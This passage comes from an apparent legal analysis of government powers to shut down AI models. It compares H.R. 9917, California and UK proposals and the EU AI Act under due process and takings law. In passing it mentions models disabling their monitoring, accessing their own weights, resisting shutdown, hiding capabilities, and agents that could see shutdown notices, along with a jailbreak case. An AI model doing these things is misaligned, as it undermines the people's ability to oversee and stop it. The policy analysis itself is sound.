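They would also have to define "catastrophic" and "imminent". Existing state law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a version of the bill that required developers to report a critical incident within 24 hours if it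 presented an "imminent threat". A loose definition does little harm in a reporting rule, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary report. In a shutdown law, the same definition could interrupt a service that millions of people use. But a strict definition could prevent regulators from acting early enough, since a model could help someone develop a weapon over several months without the threat looking imminent until near the end.

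The Sobel amendment combines a past event with a forecast. Its text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), requires the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system.
2. An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously.
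3. The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This would cover criminals who use an AI system as a tool, whereas H.R. 9917 may not. But the AI system must be available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a prototype like OpenAI's would probably not qualify.

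The British government rejected an AI kill switch in September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Yet the government was also proposing a power with a much lower threshold. Under the "vendor-related directions" in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister could tell a hospital trust or power company to stop using a supplier's product if the minister considered that a national security risk "arises or could arise" from it, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. The power is not specific to AI, and it would leave the model running for everyone else, which makes the low threshold easier to defend.

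Officials who rely on forecasts may shut down a harmless model or leave a dangerous one running. They will learn little from the first mistake, because when they shut down a model and nothing happens, nobody can easily tell whether they prevented a disaster or the model was harmless.

### A likely disaster with no covered incident

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary use the emergency power to order a developer to act only after a covered incident "has occurred". Suppose a researcher publishes a simple method for making a popular model attack water treatment plants. Criminals could start using the method within hours, but the Secretary could not yet order the developer to act, because the model has not hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or hurt anyone.

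The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only among the factors Homeland Security must consider when it writes rules on the controls companies have to build. Those rules must require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident. The bill does not clearly authorize the Secretary to order a company to suspend accounts before an incident, and suspending a few accounts would do little if anyone could copy the method.

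The gap is narrower for a model that misbehaves on its own. A model that gains access to its own weights or disables its monitoring has probably already caused a covered incident, even if the disaster is still days away. The bill therefore covers early signs of loss of control better than early signs of misuse.

This weakens Representative Ted Lieu's case for the bill as a remedy for the June order against Anthropic. The Fable 5 jailbreak does not appear to have involved any of the bill's four events, so Homeland Security could not have used its new power, and officials who wanted the model offline would have had to rely on export law or persuasion. Congress could fill the gap by allowing a short, limited order on evidence of an imminent incident, but it would have to accept that some of these orders would turn out to be unnecessary.

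### How much proof, and from whom

The proposals differ in how certain an official must be, and some hardly address the question.

| Proposal | What must already have happened | What must be in prospect | How sure the official must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | A covered incident | Nothing further | Unstated; the Secretary "determines" it |
| California report | No past incident, but the company must have failed to contain the danger | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Strong evidence, in press accounts |
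| Sobel amendment | A compromised computer system | Catastrophic risk | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Vendor-related directions | Nothing | A national security risk that exists or could arise | The minister "considers" it so |

The British cyber bill currently defines an incident as an event "capable of having" an adverse effect. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, wants to change this to "likely to have", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The same choice of words in a shutdown law could decide whether officials may act against nearly every advanced model or only a few, because a powerful model is capable of causing great harm even when it is unlikely to do so.

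In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court said that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The case was about confining mentally ill people indefinitely, which, like declaring an AI system dangerous, depends on predicting harm. The Court required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of "more likely than not". It did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric predictions might never meet that standard. An AI company has less to lose than a person facing confinement, so a law on AI shutdowns could reasonably set a lower standard than "clear and convincing".

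Comparing expected costs also supports a lower standard of proof in an emergency. If stopping a model costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in damage, the order is worth making whenever the chance of that damage exceeds 5%. But an official who imagines a large enough disaster can abuse this reasoning to justify almost any order on almost no evidence. A sensible compromise would allow a brief pause on reasonable grounds and require stronger proof to continue it.

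The government should normally carry the burden of proof, because it is restricting a lawful business. The argument for shifting the burden to the company is that the company has the logs, the weights and the engineers. H.R. 9917 partly answers this argument by letting the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony. California's plan would go further by having licensed auditors test models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, so officials would have some independent evidence before an emergency began. Shifting the burden entirely would be close to a ban, because no developer can prove that a model will never do something dangerous. A better rule would let officials draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds evidence that only it has.

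More evidence will not settle every dispute. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities. This is relevant because stopping one model achieves little if people can switch to an equally dangerous one. But if it were a complete defence, officials could never act against the first of several dangerous models. Officials should have to say whether the system adds to the danger other models already pose and, if it does not, why they have singled it out.

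Vague definitions are also a legal risk, because US courts can strike down a law that gives people no fair notice of what it forbids, though they usually tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses. A company that receives a shutdown order under H.R. 9917 will know what the Secretary wants, but the bill's reporting duty is harder to follow. The company itself must decide whether odd behaviour was a "loss-of-control scenario", and it risks a daily fine if it gets this wrong.

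### One version, a model family or the company

An order against a single version of a model is the easiest to justify, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a developer could retrain the model slightly, rename it and put it back online with the same fault. The scope of an order can also grow quickly. The Hugging Face intrusion involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype, not counting the models derived from the prototype. H.R. 9917 refers throughout to a "covered technology" but does not explain when a new version becomes a different technology.

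The cause of the danger should determine how broadly a designation applies. If the fault lies in the weights, the designation should cover every model derived from them, except any version the developer shows to be safe. If the fault lies in the safeguards, officials need only restrict the product that uses them until the developer repairs them, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

Designating a whole company as a risk requires evidence about the company itself, such as falsified logs or repeated refusals to contain its systems. One dangerous model is not enough, because the company's other products may be harmless and many customers may depend on them. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk concerned the company as a supplier, so proof that a particular Claude model was safe would not necessarily have rebutted it.

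## What process is due before and after an order

An official who has the legal power to stop an AI system and good evidence that it is dangerous can still act unlawfully by treating the company unfairly. American courts call this requirement procedural due process. The Fifth Amendment prohibits the federal government from depriving anyone, including a corporation, of property without due process, and the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states in the same way. Due process usually requires notice of what the government is doing and why, a chance to answer, and an unbiased decision-maker. The Constitution does not say when the hearing must happen, so most disputes are about whether officials may act first and how soon they must hold a hearing afterward.

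The clause also applies only if the developer has a protected interest at stake. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call the due process concerns "negligible" for a scheme that requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model, though they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company ordered to shut down a lawful model already on sale has a much stronger claim than one waiting for its first licence, because it has existing contracts and revenue, while the applicant has little more than a hope of approval.

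### Weighing a shutdown under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability payments after officials concluded from written reports that he was no longer disabled. He argued that they owed him a hearing before they stopped paying, and the Court disagreed. It weighed the private interest, the risk of a mistake and how far a further safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedures.

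The private interest at stake in a shutdown is large. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would lose about $9.6 million in a week offline, and some of its customers might never come back. Eldridge was in a better position in one respect, because a claimant who won the later hearing received full back payment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*. H.R. 9917 provides for nothing similar.

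The risk of error is also high. The Court trusted the written evidence in Eldridge's case because it was mostly routine reports by doctors. Evidence about an AI incident is harder to interpret, and OpenAI's own staff misread theirs in July. An official could easily name the wrong version of a model or base the order on a fault the company has already fixed. A half-hour call with the company's engineers would catch many such mistakes.

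But the government needs to act quickly. If a model is attacking hospital computers, even half an hour may be too long. A warning could also alert the system that officials want to stop. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the company's internal repositories, so a notice sent over the company's network might be visible to the system. Officials could avoid most of that danger by calling a named person on a separate phone line.

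Under the *Mathews* test, officials should normally at least call the company briefly before they cut off a running model, and they should hold a fuller hearing first if the danger is building slowly. If an attack is already under way, they may have to skip both, but they must give the company a prompt hearing afterward.

### When officials may act first

American courts have accepted summary action, in which the hearing follows the order, for more than a century. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded that a cold storage company hand over 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten so they could destroy it. The company wanted a hearing first, but the Court held that the city did not have to give it one because the owner could sue afterwards. LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing* explains that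 the inspectors' finding would not count against the owner in that lawsuit.

A shutdown is easier to justify than destruction, since a company can restart a model if its weights survive. But an AI company would probably get a weaker second hearing than the poultry owner was promised, because modern courts reviewing security orders tend to give officials' findings considerable weight.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) extended the principle beyond physical danger. Federal officials had seized shipments of a food supplement in several places because they thought its sales booklet misled buyers, although they did not claim the supplement was harmful. The Supreme Court said a hearing at some stage is enough where only property is at stake. This is probably the most useful precedent for a government defending a shutdown order. However, every seizure in *Ewing* led to a court case in which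 the government had to prove its allegations, whereas under H.R. 9917 the company would have to bring the case itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court later upheld orders that immediately stopped work at surface mines, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Court accepted that officials may need to act swiftly to protect public health and safety, and relied on the objective criteria in the mining law and its regulations. An inspector had to find an immediate danger to the public or significant, imminent environmental harm. H.R. 9917's loss-of-control test does not require either finding.

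The mining law also gave operators quick remedies. An operator who asked for temporary relief from a stop order was entitled to an answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials had held an informal public hearing. Under the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, either side can also be made to pay the legal costs of a challenge, including attorneys' fees, so an operator who was wrongly stopped might recover them.

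In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the regulator to suspend an Iowa bank president without a prior hearing after a grand jury had indicted him for making false statements. The Court found that the regulator had an important reason to act quickly. It also found "substantial assurance" that the suspension was not baseless, because the grand jury was independent of the regulator and had found probable cause.

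H.R. 9917 has no equivalent of the grand jury, and the two officials the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult belong to the same administration. A rapid finding by an outside laboratory would make a summary order easier to defend in court.

### How long a company can wait for a hearing

*Mallen* is also the best guide to how long officials may delay a hearing and decision. The Court considered how much the delay would hurt the person affected, why the government needed the time, and how likely the temporary decision was to be wrong. Banking law gave the regulator up to 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The Court thought 90 days would often be acceptable, partly because a hasty decision could also harm the banker.

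A developer could argue that 90 days is far too long for a shutdown. Mallen's indictment had already damaged his reputation, so the Court did not expect the suspension to damage it much further. A shutdown order may be the first public accusation against a model, and no grand jury has checked the evidence behind it.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in *Mallen*, supports the developer. New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The state did not have to hear him before suspending him, but the Court found the scheme unconstitutional because he was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The suspension of Fable 5 in June raised the same problem. It lasted 19 days, and Mallen's hearing was due 19 days after his lawyer asked for it, so a hearing on that schedule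 would have come too late to shorten Anthropic's suspension.

The form of the hearing is more flexible. The Court refused Mallen an absolute right to call witnesses. Earlier, in *Feinberg v. FDIC* (1976), a lower court had rejected a version of the same banking law that gave suspended officers no hearing at all. It thought they should have notice, a lawyer, written submissions and oral argument. H.R. 9917 does not guarantee oral argument to a company that petitions for reconsideration, though in a dispute about server logs, a conversation between engineers on both sides may be more useful than a long written submission.

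### Secret evidence and national security

An official who invokes national security still owes an American company some explanation. The leading case is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2014. CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, checks whether foreign purchases threaten national security. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace the Navy used for training. In 2012 the committee told Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects.

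The court found that the government had denied Ralls due process. The government should have told the company what action it was taking, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, but could keep classified evidence secret. The court would not review the president's conclusion about the security risk. Ralls won a fairer procedure but did not get its wind farms back, and the dispute ended in a settlement.

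*Ralls* would bind later D.C. Circuit panels hearing appeals under H.R. 9917. It could fill a serious gap in the bill, which requires the Secretary to tell Congress the basis for an order but not to give the company any reasons or evidence. Because *Ralls* did not involve an emergency, a court might let the Secretary send the evidence after the order. The evidence would be useful only if it arrived before the company's 48 hours to petition ran out.

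The June order against Anthropic is a harder case. Chamberlain's *The Off Switch*, a law firm's commentary, objects that the company had no opportunity to fix the problem and no formal findings to contest. It wrongly states that there was no written order. Lutnick did send a letter, but it did not explain the finding. Under *Ralls*, Anthropic could have demanded the unclassified evidence. The government would probably have replied that nobody has a constitutional right to export. Anthropic could then have pointed to its American customers, although officials would say that cutting them off was the company's own choice.

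Export law also offers a company little review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A company that sued would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. It can normally appeal within the Commerce Department, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the export bureau. The original decision stays in effect during the appeal unless that official agrees to pause it.

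Courts have held that foreign organisations without property or a presence in the United States cannot claim due process there, so a foreign developer such as DeepSeek might have no constitutional right to a hearing.

### The timetable in H.R. 9917

The U.S. House bill gives a company 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration. The petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of its issuance.

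Had the Secretary used this power at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic, the deadlines would have been:

- **5:21 pm on Sunday 14 June** for the company's petition;
- **5:21 pm on Friday 19 June** for the Secretary's answer, if the company used its full 48 hours;
- **11 August** for a petition to the court.

The company would have had one weekend to find out what the government thought was wrong, investigate it and write a response. A large developer could probably manage this if it had the evidence, but the Secretary could then refuse by taking no action.

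The silence rule benefits the company by preventing the agency from keeping it waiting indefinitely. But an agency that refuses by staying silent does not answer the company's arguments. Judges normally assess an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, so they would have only the original order and whatever record supported it. Congress could keep the deadline and still require a short written answer.

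A company that disobeyed throughout the seven-day administrative stage could face a penalty of $140 million, at $20 million a day. If the department counted calendar dates, the seven days could span eight dates, and the penalty could reach $160 million. Disobeying for the full 60 days would raise the maximum to $1.2 billion. Because a fine requires a hearing first, a company has more procedural protection under the bill when it faces a fine than when it faces a shutdown, even though the shutdown may cost it more.

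The Supreme Court said in *Ex parte Young* (1908), a case about railway rates, that penalties can be unconstitutional if they are so severe that nobody dares to test an order in court. H.R. 9917 would probably survive that objection because a company could obey the order and still challenge it, though the company would lose revenue in the meantime.

The bill does not appear to require a company to seek reconsideration before it goes to court. But the D.C. Circuit generally treats a court petition as premature while the same company's request for reconsideration is pending, so the company might have to choose between going to court quickly and first spending up to seven days seeking reconsideration from the Secretary. If the Secretary refuses on the seventh day, the company has 53 days left to file in court.

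The judges could pause the order in the meantime. To get a stay, a company would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without one. The court would also weigh the harm to others and the public interest, which will often favour the government when it says that lives are at risk. The bill as drafted sets a deadline for the Secretary but none for the judges. Congress could help by requiring the court to rule on a stay request within, say, three days.

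### Hearings in California, Britain and the European Union

The EU's AI Act and the plans in California and Britain all let officials skip a full hearing in an emergency, but they offer different protections before and after the order.

| Law or proposal | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | No notice or hearing | Petition to the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| California plan | No hearing for an emergency shutdown; a company could contest lesser corrective orders first | Court challenge, with the shutdown in force meanwhile |
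| Sobel amendment | As much notice as possible to data centre operators | High Court challenge |
| AI Act | At least 10 working days to respond, except when the matter is urgent | A hearing as soon as possible if urgency prevented one, then prompt review |

Under California's plan, a company could contest a lesser corrective order before complying, but an emergency shutdown order would take effect immediately. The developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction, according to UA.News. The distinction makes sense because officials ordering a repair can usually wait for the company's answer. But it depends on officials classifying the danger honestly, since they could avoid a hearing before the order takes effect by calling the danger an emergency.

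After every shutdown order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This review could uncover a mistake that nobody had time to litigate. Legislators should not give the same office the power to issue shutdown orders, because it would be investigating its own orders.

In Britain, the Sobel amendment would give data centre operators notice and a right to challenge an order in the High Court, Computer Weekly reported. An operator may know very little about the model running on a customer's machines. The developer would know more but would have to rely on the general law, where *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) is a helpful precedent. The Treasury had shut an Iranian bank out of the British financial market over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have given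 the bank notice and a chance to respond first, since nothing had made that impractical.

European law is the most specific. Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Union's general law on policing products. Article 79 applies the same rights to measures against AI systems. Before acting, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. It must state the exact grounds for its measure, send the measure to the company without delay and explain how to challenge it.

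The authority can skip that wait if health, safety or another public interest the law protects makes the matter too urgent. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. "As soon as possible" could mean a few hours or several weeks, so H.R. 9917's fixed deadlines are better on this point. The Commission would struggle to claim urgency in its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern events from the summer. If it asked either company to restrict a model because of those events, the company should get its full 10 days.

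A company can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The challenge does not suspend the decision, but the court's president can temporarily suspend it, and in very urgent cases can do so before hearing the Commission. A provider might first have to show that a "request" under Article 93 is a decision it can challenge. The possibility of a fine for ignoring the request would support that argument.

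### Expiry and restoration

H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for an emergency order and no terms for restoring the system, so an order could outlast the danger. If a company takes 10 days to repair a model, the 48-hour period for reconsideration will already be over, and the bill provides no other procedure for asking the Secretary to lift the order. The company can write to the department, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to reply.

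American law tolerates open-ended emergency orders less when judges issue them. A federal judge who grants a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can make it last up to 14 days and extend it once for good cause. The surface mining law limits an inspector's order to 30 days unless officials hold a hearing. It would be odd to let a cabinet secretary's emergency order last longer than either of these.

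If an order expires automatically, a harmful model could return to use because officials missed a deadline or a court was busy. A short renewable order would reduce that risk. For example, the first order could last seven days and continue only if an independent body found stronger evidence. The company should be able to apply for restoration at any time with proof of a repair, and get an answer within a few days.

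California's plan would require officials to rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, UA.News reports. That is a good principle, but it leaves open who decides that the danger has passed and what evidence is enough. The Sobel amendment is more concrete, as a data centre would have to reduce the risk and introduce monitoring before restarting. Those conditions fall on the data centre's operator, so they would not help much if the fault were in the model and only the developer could repair it.

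### Who could check an order within hours

A judge in an ordinary court can decide on the day an order arrives whether the law allows it, whether it names the right company and whether to pause it for a few days, because these are familiar legal questions. The judge would need more than a night to decide whether a model is hiding a capability, particularly if government and company experts disagree.

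Courts also defer to the government on security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups even with peaceful activities, the Supreme Court said that the government's factual judgments in this area deserve respect. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. The D.C. Circuit would therefore decide what "loss-of-control scenario" means, but would probably rely on the Secretary's view of how dangerous the system was.

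A specialist panel could examine the evidence more closely. It might have one judge and two technical members, all with security clearances and one always on call. The closest American model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews applications to spy inside the United States. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorise surveillance first but must apply to the court within seven days. The same arrangement would suit an AI shutdown, because officials could act at once but would soon have to persuade someone outside the administration.

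The surveillance court has mostly heard from the government alone, and critics say this makes it too ready to agree. An AI panel could avoid this problem because the developer would know about the order and could attend. But shutdown orders should be rare, so the panel's members would get little practice. Regular exercises would help, as would giving the panel other work, such as reviewing renewals and applications for restoration.

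Some of the evidence may be too sensitive to show the company. One solution is a closed hearing, in which a lawyer with a security clearance sees the secret material and argues for the company. Britain uses special advocates for this purpose, but they generally cannot discuss the material with the company once they have seen it. This is a particular handicap in a technical dispute, because a lawyer may not realise that a suspicious line in a log is harmless when an engineer would. The company therefore needs at least one cleared engineer at the hearing. Clearances can take months, so the government would have to arrange them before any emergency.

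Courts should also ask whether they need the secret evidence. In *Bank Mellat*, the UK Supreme Court held a closed session to look at a secret judgment and concluded afterwards that the session had been pointless. The US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025 without considering the classified evidence the government had submitted. Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Court's choice not to consider that evidence, because TikTok's lawyers had not been able to see it.

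Independent auditors are better suited to checking facts than to deciding whether an order is lawful. An auditor with existing access to a model could try to reproduce a reported jailbreak within hours, or check whether a repair had worked. In the dispute over Fable 5, a result from someone with no stake in the outcome would have helped both sides. Like the grand jury's indictment in *Mallen*, it could also have given a court independent grounds to believe that the order had a basis.

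California has begun to build this capacity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to put both laws into effect faster. CalMatters reported that the panel's plan would also let the state revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence or expertise.

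This would make auditors less dependent on the companies but could make them more dependent on the state. An auditor might hesitate to contradict an official whose colleagues control its licence. An auditor that had certified the model as safe would also have a reason to defend its earlier work. A different auditor should check the facts after an emergency order, and a court should make the final decision.

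### Customers who depend on the system

H.R. 9917 gives customers notice but no right of appeal. The company notifies them after it receives the order, and the bill does not require the government to warn anyone in advance. A business whose software stops working overnight would therefore mainly learn why it stopped, too late to prepare. Chamberlain advises businesses to plan ahead by identifying which operations depend on a particular model and finding an alternative.

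The Constitution probably does not give customers much more. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's right to government payments, so many residents would have to move. The residents asked for a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to one because the government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Customers of an AI company would face the same objection, even if they lost a service they badly needed.

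A customer that has lost money because of an order can usually show the injury federal courts require for standing, the right to bring a case at all. But Congress can limit who may challenge a decision, and H.R. 9917 allows only the company to petition the D.C. Circuit. The government would cite *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which the Supreme Court stopped milk consumers from challenging federal milk price rules because the law gave that role to milk handlers. Customers could reply that a shutdown may harm them in ways the developer has no reason to raise, especially if the developer is negotiating with the same officials. Legion LegalTech was in roughly this position when it sued in June.

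Customers may also struggle to find out why the service stopped. Under the U.S. House bill, nonpublic information that a company gives the Secretary is exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. There are good reasons to protect trade secrets and descriptions of security flaws, but the exemption is broad enough to cover almost everything the company submits.

British courts are more open to affected customers, because anyone with a "sufficient interest" can seek judicial review. EU courts are stricter, and a customer challenging a Commission decision addressed to a developer normally has to show that the decision affects it directly and singles it out from other customers. Few users of a popular model could show that.

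Hospitals, utilities and other critical users should be able to send the reviewing body short written statements within the first day or two of an emergency order. The Secretary and the developer might not know that a hospital's emergency department relies on the model, and the reviewers would need to know that before deciding whether to keep it switched off. Giving every customer a hearing would make an emergency order unworkable, since a large model may have millions of users.

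## How a shutdown differs from a seizure

A shutdown order requires the owner of an AI system to stop running it. A seizure gives the government possession of the system or a copy of it. Officials need legal authority for either, so a shutdown can be unlawful even when nothing is seized. They usually need a warrant or owe compensation only when they take something.

American law has two rules about losing property to the government. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable seizures and often requires a warrant. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Police who impound a suspect's car as evidence have seized it, but they don't normally owe the owner compensation.

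A court deciding whether an order against an AI system is a shutdown or a seizure would ask whether the officials had authority, whether they interfered with possession, whether they stopped a harmful use or acquired the property, and whether a temporary stop or the disclosure of a secret requires compensation.

### Authority and the steel mills

The leading case on authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers planned to strike at 12:01 am on 9 April. A few hours earlier, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States.

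Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger American soldiers. The Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called one statute's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Officials facing a runaway model may also find a statute too slow, but *Youngstown* does not allow them to ignore it.

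Some of the justices left open the possibility that a president could act alone in a worse emergency. Justice Burton pointed out that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack. Justice Clark thought a president could act alone in a grave crisis, but had to follow any procedure Congress had prescribed. In an opinion that the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* calls influential, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress is silent and weakest when Congress has indicated that it disapproves.

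On Clark's view, the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would limit the president as well as empower the Secretary of Homeland Security. Congress has not set a procedure for stopping a runaway model, so a president could claim some freedom to improvise. If the bill became law, the president would have to follow its procedure. The bill does not mention confiscation, and it assumes that the company keeps the weights. A court would probably want clearer language before letting officials seize them.

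The steel companies won their case 55 days after Truman's order. The Supreme Court doubted that they could instead have obtained compensation for an unlawful seizure, but a recent case about evictions makes such claims easier. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords across the country from evicting tenants for unpaid rent. The Supreme Court later indicated that the CDC had almost certainly exceeded its powers. When landlords sought compensation, the government argued that an unauthorised order could not be a taking. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

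The appeals court disagreed, holding that the government may have to pay for what officials do in good faith within their normal duties, even if they misread the statute. One judge dissented, arguing that an order beyond the agency's statutory power should never count as authorised.

The government is usually not liable if Congress explicitly prohibited the act or gave the power to someone else. The Federal Circuit cited an old case about an army general who took property under a power that Congress had given only to the Secretary of War. The government owed nothing for the period before the Secretary approved. If Congress gave the power to shut down AI systems to Homeland Security and a Pentagon official ordered a shutdown instead, the developer might get the order cancelled but receive no compensation.

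If Anthropic sued over the June export order, *Darby* would help it only partly. The government probably could not avoid paying by arguing that the Commerce Department had misread export law, but Anthropic would still have to show that the order took its property. The landlords in *Darby* could not remove tenants from their buildings, whereas Anthropic kept its weights and its servers.

The government has stopped trying to overturn *Darby*, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025). *Landlord Eviction Moratorium Lawsuit Grows to 2,600* (CRE Daily, 2026) reports that by September 2026 more than 2,600 landlords had joined the case and lawyers were negotiating a settlement of roughly $1 billion, down from the $26 billion first claimed.

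### Possession, warrants and theft

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Federal Express employees had opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The agents took the parcel and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Court held that the agents had seized the parcel, but that the seizure was reasonable because they already had good reason to think it contained drugs.

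The employees had not violated the Fourth Amendment by opening the parcel, because the amendment restrains only the government and people acting for it. For the same reason, a developer has no constitutional claim against a private hacker who copies its weights, though the hacker has probably broken computer crime and trade secret laws and the developer can sue. If an agency had hired the hacker, the Constitution would apply. An official who stole weights to sell to a rival would be acting outside any official duty, so the developer would struggle to make the government pay.

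Officials normally need a warrant to seize property. A judge must find probable cause, and the warrant must describe what they may take. In an emergency they can act without one, but only while the emergency lasts. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court said that firefighters could enter a burning shop without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but that investigators who came back weeks later needed one. Officials could likewise unplug a server that was attacking a hospital, but they should get a warrant before returning to examine it.

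A shutdown order is harder to classify because the owner keeps the weights but cannot use them. The closest comparison is an order freezing a bank account, and courts disagree about whether that is a seizure. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an Islamic charity in Oregon. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., had ruled in 2002 that freezing another charity's assets was not a seizure.

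The disagreement matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding. Under H.R. 9917, however, a company would challenge an emergency order in the D.C. Circuit. The government could also argue that a freeze prevents nearly every use of money, while a developer under a shutdown order can still study and repair its model. This distinction is fair if the order allows the developer to run the model in isolation, but weaker if the order forbids all inference.

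Copying causes a similar problem, since the owner still has the original. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who wrote down the serial numbers of stereo equipment had not seized anything. But in 2014 a panel of the Second Circuit held that investigators had violated the Fourth Amendment by keeping copies of an accountant's unrelated files for more than two years. The full court later decided the case on another ground and left the question open. Whoever holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model, so the copy is worth far more than a serial number.

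### What kind of property weights are

A model's weights are stored on hardware that often belongs to a cloud provider. The developer's claim is to the information in the weights, and the law protects information less consistently than it protects hardware.

Trade secret law fits model weights best. It protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that trade secret law is often the only protection available to AI companies. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. Patents may cover specific inventions used to build a model, but not abstract ideas.

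Whether model weights are copyright works or trade secrets affects what a developer could recover. If they were copyright works, a federal statute would let their owner sue for money when the government copied them, but not stop the copying. If they are trade secrets, the developer can bring a claim under the Takings Clause, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A company that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection for them. If those weights are not copyright works either, an order against the model might interfere with the developer's servers and contracts but not with any property right in the weights.

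Even patents have an uncertain status. Musser points to a 2006 Federal Circuit decision that owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. But in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), a judge on the U.S. Court of Federal Claims concluded that patents are property under the Takings Clause. Neither decision concerns weights, but they make it risky to assume that every valuable digital file gets the same protection as a car.

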